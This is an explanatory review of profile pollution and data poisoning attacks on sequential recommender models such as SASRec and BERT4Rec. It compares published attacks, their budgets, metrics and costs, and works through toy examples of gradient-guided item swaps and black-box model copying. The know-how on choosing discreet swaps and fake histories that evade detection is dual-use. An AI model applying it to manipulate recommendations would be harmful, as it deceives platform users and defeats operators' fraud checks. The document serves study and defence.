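# Profile pollution and data poisoning attacks on sequential recommender systems: how strong they are and how easily they are detected

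## What is a sequential recommender, and what does it mean to pollute its data?

A sequential recommender is a model that predicts a user's next item from the ordered list of that user's past interactions, such as purchases, clicks or film ratings. Many older recommenders ignored this order, even though it can help predict what a user will want next. *BERT4Rec* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of someone who buys extra controllers soon after buying a Nintendo Switch but would not normally buy console accessories. A model that learns such patterns is more useful to shoppers, but an outsider can also steer what they see by altering the histories. Researchers study two main ways of doing this: profile pollution, in which the attacker changes a few interactions in the histories of real users, and data poisoning, in which the attacker adds fabricated users or histories to the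 training data.

### From a history to a ranked list

Take a shopper who has bought a game console, a carrying case and a second controller, in that order. The model represents every item in the catalogue by an embedding, a list of numbers that training adjusts until items with similar roles in people's histories have similar numbers. An encoder condenses the embeddings of the whole history into one vector, and each candidate item gets a score according to how well its own embedding lines up with that vector. For SASRec, the field's usual starting point, Huang (2025), in *Revisiting Self-Attentive Sequential Recommendation Beyond the LLM Paradigm*, gives a compact form:

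$$z_t = e(x_t) + p_t, \qquad h = f_\theta(z_1, \dots, z_T), \qquad s(j) = e(j) \cdot h$$

Here $x_t$ is the $t$-th of the $T$ items in the history, $e(x_t)$ is its embedding, and $p_t$ is a vector for position $t$, which is one way to represent the order of the items. The encoder $f_\theta$, with trained parameters $\theta$, condenses the history into the vector $h$, and $s(j)$ is the score of item $j$. The ten items with the highest scores make up the top-ten list.

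Suppose, with invented numbers, that each embedding has two entries, roughly "gaming" and "cosmetics", and that the encoder averages the embeddings in a user's history. The console (1.0, 0.0), the case (0.6, 0.3) and the controller (0.8, 0.0) average to (0.8, 0.1). A memory card at (0.9, 0.1) then scores 0.73, and a face cream at (0.0, 1.0) scores 0.10. Replacing the carrying case with a make-up bag at (0.0, 0.9) moves the average to (0.6, 0.3), which lowers the memory card's score to 0.57 and raises the face cream's to 0.30. The memory card still ranks higher, but in a catalogue of several thousand items, such an increase can move the face cream above many others. Real encoders weight items unequally and depend on their order, so one well-chosen item can affect the result much more, or much less, than it would in a simple average.

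Training sets the embeddings and the encoder. If the shopper's true next purchase was the memory card, a common loss is $-\log P(\text{memory card})$, where $P$ is the exponential of the memory card's score divided by the sum of the exponentials of all the scores. With just the two candidates above, before the swap, $P$ is 0.65 and the loss is 0.43. Training lowers this loss gradually over many histories. *Self-Attentive Sequential Recommendation* (Kang and McAuley, 2018), which introduced SASRec, uses a version that needs less computation. At each step in a history, the loss is low when the true next item has a high score and one randomly drawn item that the user never touched has a low score.

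These formulas don't include the shopper's identity. Kang and McAuley tried adding a separate vector for each user and found no gain in accuracy, presumably because the history already contains the same information. So an attacker who edits the history edits everything the model has on that person. However, these models keep only the most recent part of a long history, often 50 or 200 items, and a change further back has no effect on the next recommendation.

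### The usual victims

The attack experiments repeatedly target four models, including NARM and SASRec. *Neural Attentive Session-based Recommendation* (Li, Ren and colleagues, 2017) introduced NARM, which uses recurrent networks to process a history item by item, updating a running summary as it goes. Part of that summary covers the whole session, and part gives extra weight to the items that best indicate what the user is looking for, so that a stray click on suit trousers does not disrupt recommendations for someone looking for shirts. SASRec replaces recurrence with self-attention, the mechanism behind language models, which computes how much weight to give each earlier item when predicting the next one.

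BERT4Rec uses attention in both directions, so its representation of each item in a history can draw on the items before and after it. Sun and colleagues train it by blanking out a share of the items (20% on film ratings, 60% on the much shorter Beauty histories) and having the model fill them in. To get a recommendation, they add a blank to the end of the history. BERT4Rec's reported advantage over SASRec varies between papers, and *A Systematic Review and Replicability Study of BERT4Rec for Sequential Recommendation* (2022) attributes much of this variation to training time, because BERT4Rec reaches its best accuracy only after enough training. Two papers that attack BERT4Rec may therefore be attacking models with rather different accuracy.

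*Locker* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) adds components to BERT4Rec that use only neighbouring items. To motivate this design, He, Zhao and colleagues kept the last 20% of each history in a film dataset, put random films in front, and trained BERT4Rec on the result. Accuracy fell as the number of random films grew, which shows that irrelevant items in the histories can hurt predictions even without an attacker.

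### One name for two kinds of attack

*Defending Substitution-Based Profile Pollution Attacks on Sequential Recommenders* (Yue, Zeng and colleagues, 2022) separates pollution from poisoning by what the attacker changes. In profile pollution, the attacker alters the profiles of existing users, which malware or a malicious web page can do. In data poisoning, the attacker adds fake profiles to the training data. Attacks also differ in when the change takes effect. An inference-time attack alters the history given to a trained model and leaves the model unchanged. A training-time attack alters the data from which the operator trains or retrains the model.

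If an attacker changes users' histories when the model is fixed, meaning it is no longer being trained, only those users' recommendations change, but changing the training data can affect every user. If enough training histories put face cream next to a console, training moves the cream's embedding towards the console's, and a console buyer whose own history is untouched starts to get face cream recommendations. Data poisoning has to work at training time because a fake account's history, given to a fixed model, changes only what that account sees.

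Profile pollution can work either way, and researchers use the one name for both. Yue and colleagues substitute items in the input of a fixed model. Du, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Precision Profile Pollution Attack on Sequential Recommenders via Influence Function*, append items to users' training histories and have the model learn from the result, an attack they call INFAttack. CREAT, the attack that Su, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *Potent but Stealthy*, propose, also works through retraining, and replaces items in a subset of the training histories. In symbols, the inference-time attacker looks for an altered history $x'$ that makes the target item $t$ likely under parameters $\theta$ that stay put:

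$$x' = \arg\min_{x'} \mathcal{L}(f_\theta(x'),\, t)$$

The training-time attacker replaces a set of histories $S$ in the dataset $D$ by altered ones $S'$, and cares about the parameters that come out of training:

$$\max_{S'}\ \mathbb{E}_{u}\big[\text{exposure of } t \text{ to } u \text{ under } f_{\hat\theta}\big], \qquad \hat\theta = \arg\min_\theta \sum_{s \in (D\setminus S)\cup S'} \mathcal{L}(s;\theta)$$

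This problem takes much more computation, because checking one candidate change exactly would mean retraining the whole model. Attackers therefore have to estimate the effect.

Mixing up the two settings can make published comparisons misleading. Du and colleagues compare INFAttack with two earlier attacks. For Locker, they list 30 figures for the clean model and the earlier attacks across five datasets. All 30 match, to the third decimal, the figures that Yue and colleagues had obtained on a fixed model. Retraining on altered data would not reproduce them so exactly. The Locker comparison almost certainly sets retrained results for INFAttack beside fixed-model results for the earlier attacks, so it is a poor guide to which attack is stronger.

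On a live platform, a single edit could affect both the next recommendation and the next training run, because the same log may supply both. An inference-time attack can also affect training indirectly. Huang points out that a recommender's suggestions shape the behaviour on which it later trains. An item that the attack pushes in front of users can collect real clicks, which then enter the training data without further action by the attacker.

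### What the attacker knows and wants

In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the model's internals. Yue and colleagues assume access to the trained weights, while Du and colleagues assume access to the model, its training loss and the original training data. These are strong assumptions for an outside attacker. Yue and colleagues make theirs deliberately, to measure the attack by itself and test their defences under harsh conditions.

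A black-box attacker can only submit histories and see the resulting recommendations. Such an attacker usually builds a surrogate model, a copy of the victim trained on its outputs. *Black-Box Attacks on Sequential Recommenders via Data-Free Model Extraction* (2021) describes how to do this without any of the victim's training data. The attacker generates synthetic histories, collects the victim's recommendations for them, and trains the copy to give the same recommendations. The attacker then computes the attack on the copy, which is fully visible, and uses it against the original. The paper's experiments cover both profile pollution and data poisoning. Su and colleagues rely on this line of work when they assume an attacker who either knows the architecture and loss or has already extracted a surrogate. An attack computed on an imperfect copy may well be weaker against the original, so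 white-box results are better read as what a well-informed attacker could do than as what any attacker would achieve.

Attacks also differ in aim. A targeted attack promotes one chosen product, the target item $t$. An untargeted attack degrades the recommendations by making the user's true next item $y$ as unlikely as possible. In the inference-time formula, the attacker then maximises $\mathcal{L}(f_\theta(x'), y)$ instead of minimising the loss for $t$. Most work on training-time pollution is about promotion. Du and colleagues note that an attacker can demote a product by promoting others.

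### Measuring exposure

Two metrics record how far a targeted attack succeeds. Let $r_u$ be the rank of the target item in user $u$'s recommendations and $U$ the set of users. The hit rate is the share of users who get the target item in their top $K$:

$$\mathrm{HR@}K = \frac{1}{|U|}\sum_{u\in U} \mathbb{1}[r_u \le K]$$

NDCG (normalised discounted cumulative gain) also gives credit for a high position within the top $K$. With a single target item it reduces to

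$$\mathrm{NDCG@}K = \frac{1}{|U|}\sum_{u\in U} \frac{\mathbb{1}[r_u \le K]}{\log_2(r_u+1)}$$

Suppose five users have the target item at ranks 1, 3, 8, 25 and 400. Three have it in their top ten, so HR@10 is 0.6. Those three contribute 1, 0.5 and 0.315 to NDCG@10, and the other two contribute nothing, so NDCG@10 is 1.815 / 5 = 0.363. If an attack lifts the fourth user's rank from 25 to 10, HR@10 rises to 0.8 and NDCG@10 to 0.421. If it instead lifts the fifth user's rank from 400 to 11, neither metric changes.

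Some papers report Recall@10, which equals HR@10 when there is only one item to find. More confusingly, papers also use these metrics to measure ordinary accuracy, with the user's true next item in place of the target. A high HR@10 can therefore mean a good recommender or a successful attack, depending on whether it was computed for the true next item or the target item.

Figures from different papers are not directly comparable, so the safe comparison is between an attacked model and the clean model in the same table. For NARM on the smaller film dataset, before any attack, Yue and colleagues report a target-item hit rate of 0.150, while Su and colleagues report 0.017. Part of the gap comes from the choice of targets, since the first figure is an average over 15 items from popular to obscure and the second is for targets of medium popularity. The length of the ranked list probably explains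 another part. Kang and McAuley rank the item of interest against 100 randomly drawn items, a protocol Yue and colleagues follow, whereas He and colleagues rank against the full catalogue. By chance, an item lands in the top ten of 101 about 10% of the time, and in the top ten of 3,416 about 0.3% of the time. Huang adds that ranking against a sample instead of the full catalogue can change which model scores better.

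### Datasets, budgets and the basic trade-off

Studies often use three public datasets. ML-1M and ML-20M contain film ratings from the MovieLens site, and Beauty contains Amazon reviews of beauty products. Researchers treat any rating or review as an interaction, whether it is positive or negative.

| Dataset | Users | Items | Average history length | One item as a share of an average history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
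| ML-1M | 6,040 | 3,416 | 165 | 0.6% |
| Beauty | 22,363 | 12,101 | 9 | 11% |
| ML-20M | 138,493 | 18,345 | 144 | 0.7% |

(Other versions of Beauty are in circulation; the one in Sun and colleagues has 40,226 users. Du and colleagues list an average length of 13 for ML-20M, which looks like a slip, since the sparsity they give for the same dataset fits 144.)

The last column matters for the attacker's budget, which is the number of interactions changed per history together with the share of histories changed or added. The three pollution papers all keep to one or two items per history. That is a tiny part of a history on ML-1M, but on Beauty a single item is a ninth of the average user's history. The total also depends on the share of histories the attacker can change. Du and colleagues let the attacker add two items to every user's history on ML-1M and one on Beauty, or roughly 12,000 and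 22,000 interactions in all. That is about 1.2% of the ML-1M data and 11% of Beauty. Su and colleagues limit the attacker to 10% of the histories, which lowers the totals to about 0.12% and 1.1%.

At any budget, stronger changes move the model more but also leave more traces. The make-up bag in the toy example worked because it was so unlike the carrying case it replaced, but a platform might look for such an odd purchase between a console and a controller. A patterned console cover would look more natural but promote the face cream less effectively. The attack papers use different constraints as proxies for stealth. Yue and colleagues require a minimum similarity between the old item and the new one, Du and colleagues cap the number of added items so that the recommender stays accurate, and Su and colleagues restrict the distribution shift, the statistical difference between the polluted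 histories and the clean ones they replace. A direct measure would be the detection rate at a fixed false-positive rate, meaning the share of polluted histories that a detector flags when it also flags, say, 1% of the clean ones.

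## Is poisoning with fake accounts impractical, and is tampering with real ones easier?

Su and colleagues justify their pollution attack, CREAT, partly by arguing that poisoning is impractical because it requires access to user accounts on a large scale or the ability to create many fake profiles. They give no figure there, but Mao, Wang and colleagues (2025) write in *IndirectAD* that earlier attacks typically needed fake users equal to at least 1% of the user base, which is 10,000 accounts on a platform with a million users.

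By the same arithmetic, profile pollution looks impractical too. CREAT alters 10% of the histories, which on that platform would belong to 100,000 real people. Profile pollution is more practical than poisoning only if tampering with a real account is much easier than creating a fake one, or if poisoning needs far more accounts than recent attacks use.

### From fake ratings to fake sequences

Fake-account attacks are older than sequential recommenders. Researchers first studied these attacks, which they called shilling, on systems that recommend whatever people with similar ratings liked. The attacker's accounts rate ordinary films much as other people do, so that they resemble many real users, and then give the target film the top rating. In a variation called the bandwagon attack, they also give high ratings to very popular films, because many real users do the same.

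A next-item recommender usually ignores ratings, so the attacker has to manipulate which items occur together and in what order. Yang, Gong and Cai did this in 2017 with fake co-visitations: users under the attacker's control visit both the target item and another item so that the system treats the two as related. Mao and colleagues list YouTube, Amazon, eBay and Yelp among the sites that Yang, Gong and Cai attacked.

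Fake users who simply pair the target item with popular items do little against a modern model. In *Diversity-aware Dual-promotion Poisoning Attack on Sequential Recommendation*, Zhao, Zheng and colleagues (2025) added 1% of such users to the Beauty data, and the target's HR@10 on SASRec went from 0.0001 to 0.0003. More recent attacks therefore search for fake histories that the model will learn more from.

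Zhang, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Practical Data Poisoning Attack against Next-Item Recommendation*, built a poisoning attack called LOKI. An outsider can't make the platform retrain its model to test a fake history, so LOKI uses a simulator made of several recommenders, which the attacker trains on the platform's data and whose rankings are combined in a weighted vote. Retraining even the simulator for every trial would take too long, so LOKI estimates how one extra history would shift the target's scores, using an influence function, the technique behind INFAttack. A reinforcement-learning agent composes the fake histories step by step and gets the estimated rise in those scores as its reward. To keep the number of choices manageable, the agent picks a group of items at each step, and LOKI then draws an item from that group. One group holds the target items, another holds everything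 the target users have already chosen, and the rest are clusters of similar items. PoisonRec (2020) also uses reinforcement learning against black-box recommenders.

Zhang and colleagues (2020) tested LOKI on the Beauty dataset with about 671 fake accounts, equal to 3% of the number of real users. Each account had 15 actions, which together added about 10,000 actions to the dataset's 146,031, an increase of about 7%. The display rate, effectively HR@10 among the target users, reached 0.055 on FPMC, a fairly simple sequential model that combines a user's long-term taste with the last step from item to item. On average, LOKI's display rate was more than eight times that of the best simple attack.

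The evidence for LOKI is thinner than the paper's abstract suggests. The abstract describes tests on four victim models and two datasets, but the experiments cover only two models on one dataset, and one of those models, BPRMF, ignores the order of interactions. With only 20 target users, a display rate of 0.055 corresponds to about one user. The attacker is also assumed to see every user's full history, which makes the attack less practical than the paper's title suggests.

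### What 1% can do to a modern model

Some sequential recommenders are first pre-trained to learn general patterns from the histories themselves, for instance by matching two altered copies of the same history. *Poisoning Self-supervised Learning Based Sequential Recommendations* (2023) describes an attack on this stage that needs no knowledge of the model and no queries to it. The attack generates fake histories with a generative adversarial network, in which one network learns to produce histories while another learns to tell them from real ones. The abstract reports that a "tiny amount" of fake users got the target recommended thousands of times as often as before.

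That multiple can mislead, because an unpopular item starts with a hit rate near zero. Zhao and colleagues reran the attack on Beauty with 1% fake users. HR@10 on SASRec rose 245-fold, from 0.0001 to 0.0245, but only about one user in forty saw the target. On CL4SRec, which unlike SASRec uses self-supervised learning, the attack reached a similar 0.0267 but cut the recommender's ordinary accuracy by half, from 0.0756 to 0.0372, which a platform would probably notice. Accuracy barely changed on the two other datasets, Amazon reviews of sports goods and of toys, so the drop may be specific to Beauty.

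Zhao and colleagues' own attack, DDSP, starts from the observation that promoting a target usually harms the rest of the list. Let $\hat y_{ui}$ be the score of item $i$ for user $u$, let $t$ be the target, and let $\Gamma_u$ be the user's current top list. A common attack loss, and the one that DDSP puts in its place, are

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{common}} = \sum_u \sum_{i \in \Gamma_u} g(\hat y_{ui} - \hat y_{ut}), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{DDSP}} = \sum_u \sum_{i \in \Gamma_u} (\hat y_{ui} - \hat y_{ut})^2$$

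where $g$ is an S-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1. Lowering the common loss raises the target's score and lowers the scores of the items the user likes. It also goes on doing so after the target has caught up, since $g$ is steepest where the two scores are equal. The squared difference stops pushing at that point. Take the memory card and the face cream from the earlier example, at 0.73 and 0.10. The squared loss pulls hard on a gap of 0.63, weakly on a gap of 0.05, and not at all once the scores meet.

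As long as the target is behind the preferred items, the squared loss raises the target and lowers the preferred items. The ordinary recommendation loss, which DDSP trains at the same time, brings the preferred items back up. Zhao and colleagues call the squared loss dual promotion on the grounds that both items move towards the user, though the squared loss alone doesn't do this. Its advantage is that it conflicts less with the recommendation loss, so the attacker can train on both together. A further term in the loss pulls the target's embedding towards the items in users' top lists and away from all others.

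DDSP then generates the fake histories with the attacker's own SASRec model. It starts each history with a random item and repeatedly adds one of the model's recommendations. On its own, this procedure tends to insert the target over and over, because the model has learned to recommend it. DDSP therefore scores each candidate history by a weighted sum of the model's average rating of its items and the average distance between their embeddings. More varied histories look less odd and put the target next to a wider range of products.

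With 1% fake users, each with an average number of interactions, the results on SASRec were as follows.

| Dataset | Fake users | Target's HR@10, before and after | Real users who see the target | Recommender's accuracy, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beauty | 224 | 0.0001, 0.0429 | about 960 | 0.0770, 0.0732 |
| Sports | 356 | 0.0003, 0.0594 | about 2,110 | 0.0368, 0.0355 |
| Toys | 194 | 0.0002, 0.0466 | about 900 | 0.0833, 0.0817 |

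So each fake account caused the target to be recommended to four to six real people. On Sports, the attacked model placed an unpopular product in users' top tens more often than their true next item. DDSP reduces accuracy only slightly, but its advantage on this measure is also small. On Beauty, an attack with random items lowered accuracy to 0.0730 without promoting the target.

The benefit of the refinements varies. On Beauty, the squared loss alone gave 0.0303, and the full method with its simpler search gave 0.0404. On Toys, the squared loss alone gave 0.0406, while the full method's result is 0.0402 in one of the paper's tables and 0.0440 in another. Each dataset also has only one target item, drawn from the least popular ones. Still, across three datasets and two models, a few hundred fake histories of average length can get an obscure item into 3% to 6% of top-ten lists.

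### Going below 1%

Mao and colleagues designed IndirectAD to break the 1% barrier by also promoting a "trigger" item that is easier to promote to the target users. For example, face cream is hard to promote to people who buy consoles, so the attacker also promotes a gaming headset, which is easy. The fake histories contain both items, so the recommender learns to suggest the face cream to people who seem interested in headsets. To find the trigger, the attacker runs one round of a trial attack for each candidate on a substitute model and keeps the item whose attack loss falls most. The attacker then optimises the fake histories for both items at once. If the attacker instead chooses the trigger by its existing rank among the target users, 0.53% of them see the target, compared with 1.14% for the full method.

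On Amazon book reviews, budgets of 0.1% and 0.05% allow only 10 and five fake accounts, respectively. Mao and colleagues compute these percentages from the half of the data that the attacker sees, so the fake accounts are an even smaller share of all 21,965 users. On ML-1M, the same budgets allow only three accounts and one.

On Books, the share of target users who got the target item in their top 20 rose from zero to 0.38% with five accounts and to 1.14% with 10. An existing fake-profile attack left the share at zero in both cases. The increases probably represent four and 12 users out of 1,050, since every figure for this group is a multiple of 1/1,050. The group also favours the attack because its members have similar tastes. For randomly chosen target users, the share with 10 accounts was 0.40%.

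There are two more reasons for caution about the smallest budgets. First, on ML-1M, a single fake account raised the target's hit rate on one model from 7.04% to 7.25%, but the clean version of that model scored 6.41% in one run and 7.04% in the other, so the apparent gain is much smaller than the variation between clean runs. Second, the comparison with the older attack isn't stable. In a separate detection experiment, again with Books, the same victim model and randomly chosen users, the older attack reached 0.31% with 10 accounts. With five accounts, it reached 0.15% against IndirectAD's 0.19%, a difference smaller than the variation between IndirectAD's own runs.

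None of the three victim models in these experiments is sequential; they all learn from which items appear in the same user's history, regardless of order. A sequential model might be easier to influence this way, since the attacker could always place the target straight after the trigger. It might also be harder, since a few accounts would supply very few such transitions. IndirectAD shows that fake accounts making up well below 1% of users can have some effect on some recommenders, but not that ten accounts would influence SASRec or BERT4Rec.

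It's also uncertain whether the number of fake accounts needed grows in proportion to the number of users. All the experiments use datasets with roughly 6,000 to 36,000 users. An attacker on a platform with a million users might need 10,000 accounts to match DDSP. But someone who only wants to reach buyers of one type of product may need only enough accounts to outweigh the real histories involving those products, which would be fewer. Mao and colleagues warn against reading their results as evidence about large commercial platforms.

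### Tampering with real histories

Profile pollution requires an attacker to alter other users' interaction histories, and the experiments on SASRec and similar models assume the attacker can do this. The best evidence that it is possible comes from older studies of live services.

*Take This Personally* (Xing, Meng and colleagues, 2013) showed that an outside website could add false activity to the records that YouTube, Google and Amazon kept on its visitors. The attack worked because these services recorded what signed-in users did even on other sites, and accepted forged clicks as real ones. The attacker didn't need a user's password or a browser flaw. Since the weakness was in the services' own tracking, Xing and colleagues concluded that only the services could fix it.

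On YouTube, the researchers picked 100 channels at random from the 2,000 with the most subscribers and tried to promote 25 videos from each. For each channel, they polluted a new account and then checked the suggestions beside 114 different videos. At the time, two of the 20 to 40 suggestions beside each video depended on the user's history, and the promoted videos took both places every time. A new account is the easiest possible target because it has no real history to compete with the false one.

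Xing and colleagues also created a channel with two videos that YouTube had no reason to connect. Volunteers watched one after the other, and fewer than 70 views of each were enough for YouTube to start treating them as related. The attack could then place one video in a victim's history to promote the other. This combines poisoning, in which a small group of cooperating users creates a connection that affects everyone, with pollution, which exploits that connection to target particular people.

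The attack had more limited results on the other two services. It sharply raised most websites in a victim's Google results for a short time, and a smaller set for longer. It also got Amazon to recommend products that were already reasonably popular, which is much easier than promoting an item that almost nobody buys, as DDSP does.

A year later, *Your Online Interests* (Meng, Xing and colleagues, 2014) applied the idea to advertising. Advertisers pay more to reach people with particular interests, and an ad exchange infers those interests from the pages people visit. A dishonest publisher can make its visitors appear to have lucrative interests and collect more for the adverts it shows them. Meng and colleagues tested this on DoubleClick, one of the largest exchanges, by replaying the browsing records of 619 real users. They influenced up to 74% of adverts when the advertiser targeted people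 who had visited its own site, but only up to 12% when the exchange targeted general interests. Publishers' average revenue rose by up to 33%.

The gap between 74% and 12% matters for recommenders too. A single visit is enough to trigger the first kind of advert, while adverts based on general interests depend on a whole browsing record, in which a few false entries count for less. Sequential models are probably between the two in vulnerability, since they use the whole recent history but can weight one item in it heavily.

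These studies show that outsiders have been able to pollute real profiles on major services, and that someone could profit from it. However, they are more than a decade old, and the vulnerabilities they used may since have been fixed. They also support only one form of pollution, in which forged visits add entries to a history without changing existing ones. That fits INFAttack, but CREAT and the attack by Yue and colleagues replace existing items, which would require some control over the account or the platform's records.

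### Copying a black-box recommender

Whether the accounts are fake or real, the attacker has to choose which items to put in them. Nearly all the attacks above use a surrogate model to do this, but they assume very different levels of access to data. LOKI assumes the full activity log. Zhao and colleagues train their SASRec on 10% of the real interactions, reasoning that shops publish many of their customers' reviews. The extraction method that Yue and colleagues introduced in 2021 needs no real histories but has to query the victim model repeatedly, which Zhao and colleagues point out might expose the attacker.

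To build each synthetic history, the attacker submits a single random item, gets back a ranked list, adds one of the recommended items and submits the longer history. After enough rounds, the histories reflect the victim's own idea of what follows what. A typical loss for training the copy on a ranked list $i_1, \dots, i_k$ is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pair}} = \frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{j=1}^{k-1}\max\{0,\ s(i_{j+1}) - s(i_j) + \delta_1\} + \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\max\{0,\ s(i_j^-) - s(i_j) + \delta_2\}$$

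where $s$ is the copy's score and $i_j^-$ is an item sampled as a negative example. The first sum is zero when the copy scores every listed item above the next one by at least the margin $\delta_1$. The second is zero when it scores every listed item above its negative example by at least $\delta_2$.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A Cognitive Distribution and Behavior-Consistent Framework for Black-Box Attacks on Recommender*, add a term that also uses each item's rank. The item in position $j$ gets a value of $\alpha^{j-1}$, a softmax turns these values into probabilities, and the copy learns to match them. The term is based on the idea from psychology that people give less attention to items further down a list. The best setting fits this idea rather poorly, because its curve is nearly flat. With $\alpha = 0.97$ and a temperature of 0.5, the top item in a list of ten gets about 13%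 of the probability and the last one about 8%. A steeper curve ($\alpha = 0.7$) made the copy worse. The method improves on its predecessors, but probably because it extracts more information from each list, not because it imitates human attention.

Top-ten agreement measures how closely a copy matches the victim by the share of items that their top-ten lists have in common. The table gives it for the 2021 method, which Zhang and colleagues (2026) reran, and for their own method. Steam is a dataset from the video-game platform, and Beauty refers to the larger version of the Beauty dataset, with 40,226 users.

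| Victim | ML-1M | Steam | Beauty |
|---|---|---|---|
| NARM | 0.75, 0.76 | 0.72, 0.76 | 0.38, 0.47 |
| SASRec | 0.66, 0.72 | 0.70, 0.78 | 0.42, 0.43 |
| BERT4Rec | 0.58, 0.63 | 0.61, 0.72 | 0.34, 0.36 |

Su and colleagues cite the 2021 method and a newer one, Sim4Rec (2025), as evidence that an attacker can reliably approximate a black-box recommender. That seems fair for ML-1M and Steam, but on Beauty more than half of the copy's recommendations differ from the original's in every case. Shops with huge catalogues and short user histories are more like Beauty than like a film site.

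A copy's accuracy doesn't show that it is faithful either, and an attacker needs a copy that makes the same recommendations as the victim. The newer copy of SASRec on Beauty finds users' true next items almost as often as the original (0.489 against 0.493), yet their top-ten lists overlap by only 43%.

How faithful the copy has to be depends on the attack. For pollution of a fixed model, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report success rates of 0.93 to 0.98 even in the black-box setting. They add up to ten items to a history on ML-1M, and in their printed example the target appears more than once among the added items. A rough copy may be enough when the attacker can change the history this much.

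Poisoning seems to lose more of its effect when the victim differs from the model used to plan the attack. *Sharpness-Aware Poisoning* (Xie, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports results on ML-1M for an existing attack planned on a model called WRMF. The fake users raised the targets' hit rate by 32% when the victim was also WRMF, but by only 16% to 22% on three other types of model. None of these is a sequential recommender, but DDSP shows the same tendency. Zhao and colleagues planned it on SASRec, and when they used it on CL4SRec, the target's HR@10 was lower than on SASRec by 26% on Beauty, 31% on Sports and 7% on Toys. CL4SRec is closely related to SASRec, so a less similar victim might well reduce the effect further.

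### Which accounts cost more?

The table below sets the published budgets side by side. A dash means that the attack has no figure for that dataset.

| Attack | Accounts | Share of users | ML-1M | Beauty | Items per account |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LOKI | fake | 3% | – | 671 | 15 |
| DDSP | fake | 1% | – | 224 | about 9 |
| IndirectAD | fake | 0.05% to 0.1% | 1 to 3 | – | – |
| Zhang and colleagues (2026) | real | 1% | 60 | 402 | 10 on ML-1M, 2 on Beauty |
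| CREAT | real | 10% | 604 | 2,236 | 1 or 2 |
| INFAttack | real | 100% | 6,040 | 22,363 | 2 on ML-1M, 1 on Beauty |

On ML-20M, CREAT's 10% of users is 13,849 people, while a 1% poisoning attack would need 1,385 fake accounts. Pollution that works through retraining therefore requires at least ten times as many accounts as poisoning. Zhang and colleagues (2026) attack a fixed model, so tampering with sixty accounts reaches at most sixty people, whereas DDSP's 224 fake accounts reached nearly a thousand.

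The comparison is different when measured in interactions. On Beauty, 224 fake users with nine items each add about 2,000 interactions, close to the 2,200 or so that CREAT changes. On ML-1M, where the average history has 165 films, 60 fake users with histories of that length would add almost 10,000 interactions, whereas CREAT changes about 1,200. When histories are long, pollution takes fewer interactions than adding fake users, because real users have already supplied the rest of each history.

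Assuming equal effectiveness, CREAT would be cheaper than a 1% poisoning attack only if a fake account cost more than ten times as much as a tampered one. For CREAT to be cheaper than LOKI's 3% poisoning attack, a fake account would have to cost a little over three times as much. These thresholds are rough at best because the studies use different targets and victims.

Evidence on prices is scattered. Zhang and colleagues (2020) write that attackers can easily buy controlled accounts on the underground market, citing a news report about dishonest Amazon sellers. Xing and colleagues found sellers in 2013 who charged $15 for 40,000 YouTube views and $30 for 10,000 subscribers, or about a third of a cent per subscriber. Fake activity was clearly cheap in bulk, but those buyers got one simple action, repeated many times, from accounts they didn't run. A poisoning attack needs accounts that each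 follow a particular sequence of nine or fifteen items, and in an online shop some of those steps may be real purchases.

Mao and colleagues also mention practical obstacles to using fake accounts: limits on how many accounts one device or internet address can register, the labour of running them, and the platform's checks for bots and fraud. A real account has already passed the registration checks and has a genuine history, which ought to make it more valuable to an attacker, but not necessarily more expensive to use. In the demonstrations on YouTube and DoubleClick, the attacker never took over an account. The main expense was getting people to visit a web page, and a dishonest publisher already has visitors.

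Whether pollution is the more practical option depends heavily on how the attacker gains access. If a service accepts forged activity, someone with a busy website could cheaply add an item to thousands of users' histories, but couldn't choose which users to target or remove anything from their histories. If the service blocks forged activity and the attacker has to break into accounts one by one, 604 real accounts are likely to cost far more than 60 fake ones, and Su and colleagues' argument then counts against their own attack.

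## How can one or two changed items redirect a user's recommendations?

An attacker who can edit a real user's history may need to change only a little of it, because a recommender gives some items far more weight than others. With a copy of the model, the attacker can work out which item counts most and what to replace it with. The attacks below all happen at inference time, without retraining the model.

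### A swap in a three-item history

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that each embedding has two entries, "gaming" and "cosmetics". A shopper has bought a game (1, 0), a headset (0.9, 0.1) and a games-themed mug (0.8, 0.2), in that order. This time the encoder doesn't take a plain average. It uses attention weights of 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6, so the latest purchase counts three times as much as either of the others:

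$$h = 0.2\,(1, 0) + 0.2\,(0.9, 0.1) + 0.6\,(0.8, 0.2) = (0.86,\ 0.14)$$

The model has two candidates to recommend. Another game at (1, 0) scores 0.86, and the attacker's target, a face cream at (0, 1), scores 0.14. A softmax turns these scores into probabilities of about 0.67 and 0.33.

The attacker now replaces the mug with a games-themed soap set at (0.4, 0.9). The history vector moves to (0.62, 0.56), and the face cream's probability rises to 0.49. If the soap set had replaced the game at the start of the history instead, the probability would have reached only 0.40.

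The soap set is also fairly similar to the mug, with a cosine similarity of about 0.62 (1 means the embeddings point the same way, and 0 means they are at right angles). Replacing the mug with the face cream would have raised the face cream's probability further, to 0.56, but its similarity to the mug is only 0.24. The attacker can also make a second discreet swap. Replacing the headset with another soap set, at a similarity of just over 0.5, raises the face cream's probability to 0.55, higher than the game's.

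### Searching for the best swap

With three items, the attacker could try every possible change. A full-length history on ML-1M has 200 items, and any of 3,416 films could go in each place. There are nearly 700,000 possible single swaps for one user and more than 200 billion pairs of swaps, so attackers look for shortcuts.

The simplest approach is to add items similar to the target, on the assumption that they will make the recommender more likely to suggest it. SimAlter, a baseline in *Black-Box Attacks on Sequential Recommenders via Data-Free Model Extraction*, adds the target to a user's history, alternating it with its closest neighbours in the embedding space, regardless of what the history already contains.

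A gradient takes the history into account. Let the attack loss be $-\log P(t)$, where $t$ is the target. The gradient with respect to one item's embedding gives the rate at which this loss would change if each entry of the embedding increased slightly. In the toy example, with the attention weights held constant, the gradient for the item in position $i$ is

$$g_i = w_i\Big(\sum_j P(j)\,e(j) - e(t)\Big)$$

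where $w_i$ is the item's attention weight and the sum runs over the candidates. This comes to (0.40, −0.40) for the mug and (0.13, −0.13) for the game and the headset. The signs show that less "gaming" and more "cosmetics" would lower the loss, and the sizes show that a small change to the mug would do three times as much as the same change to either of the others.

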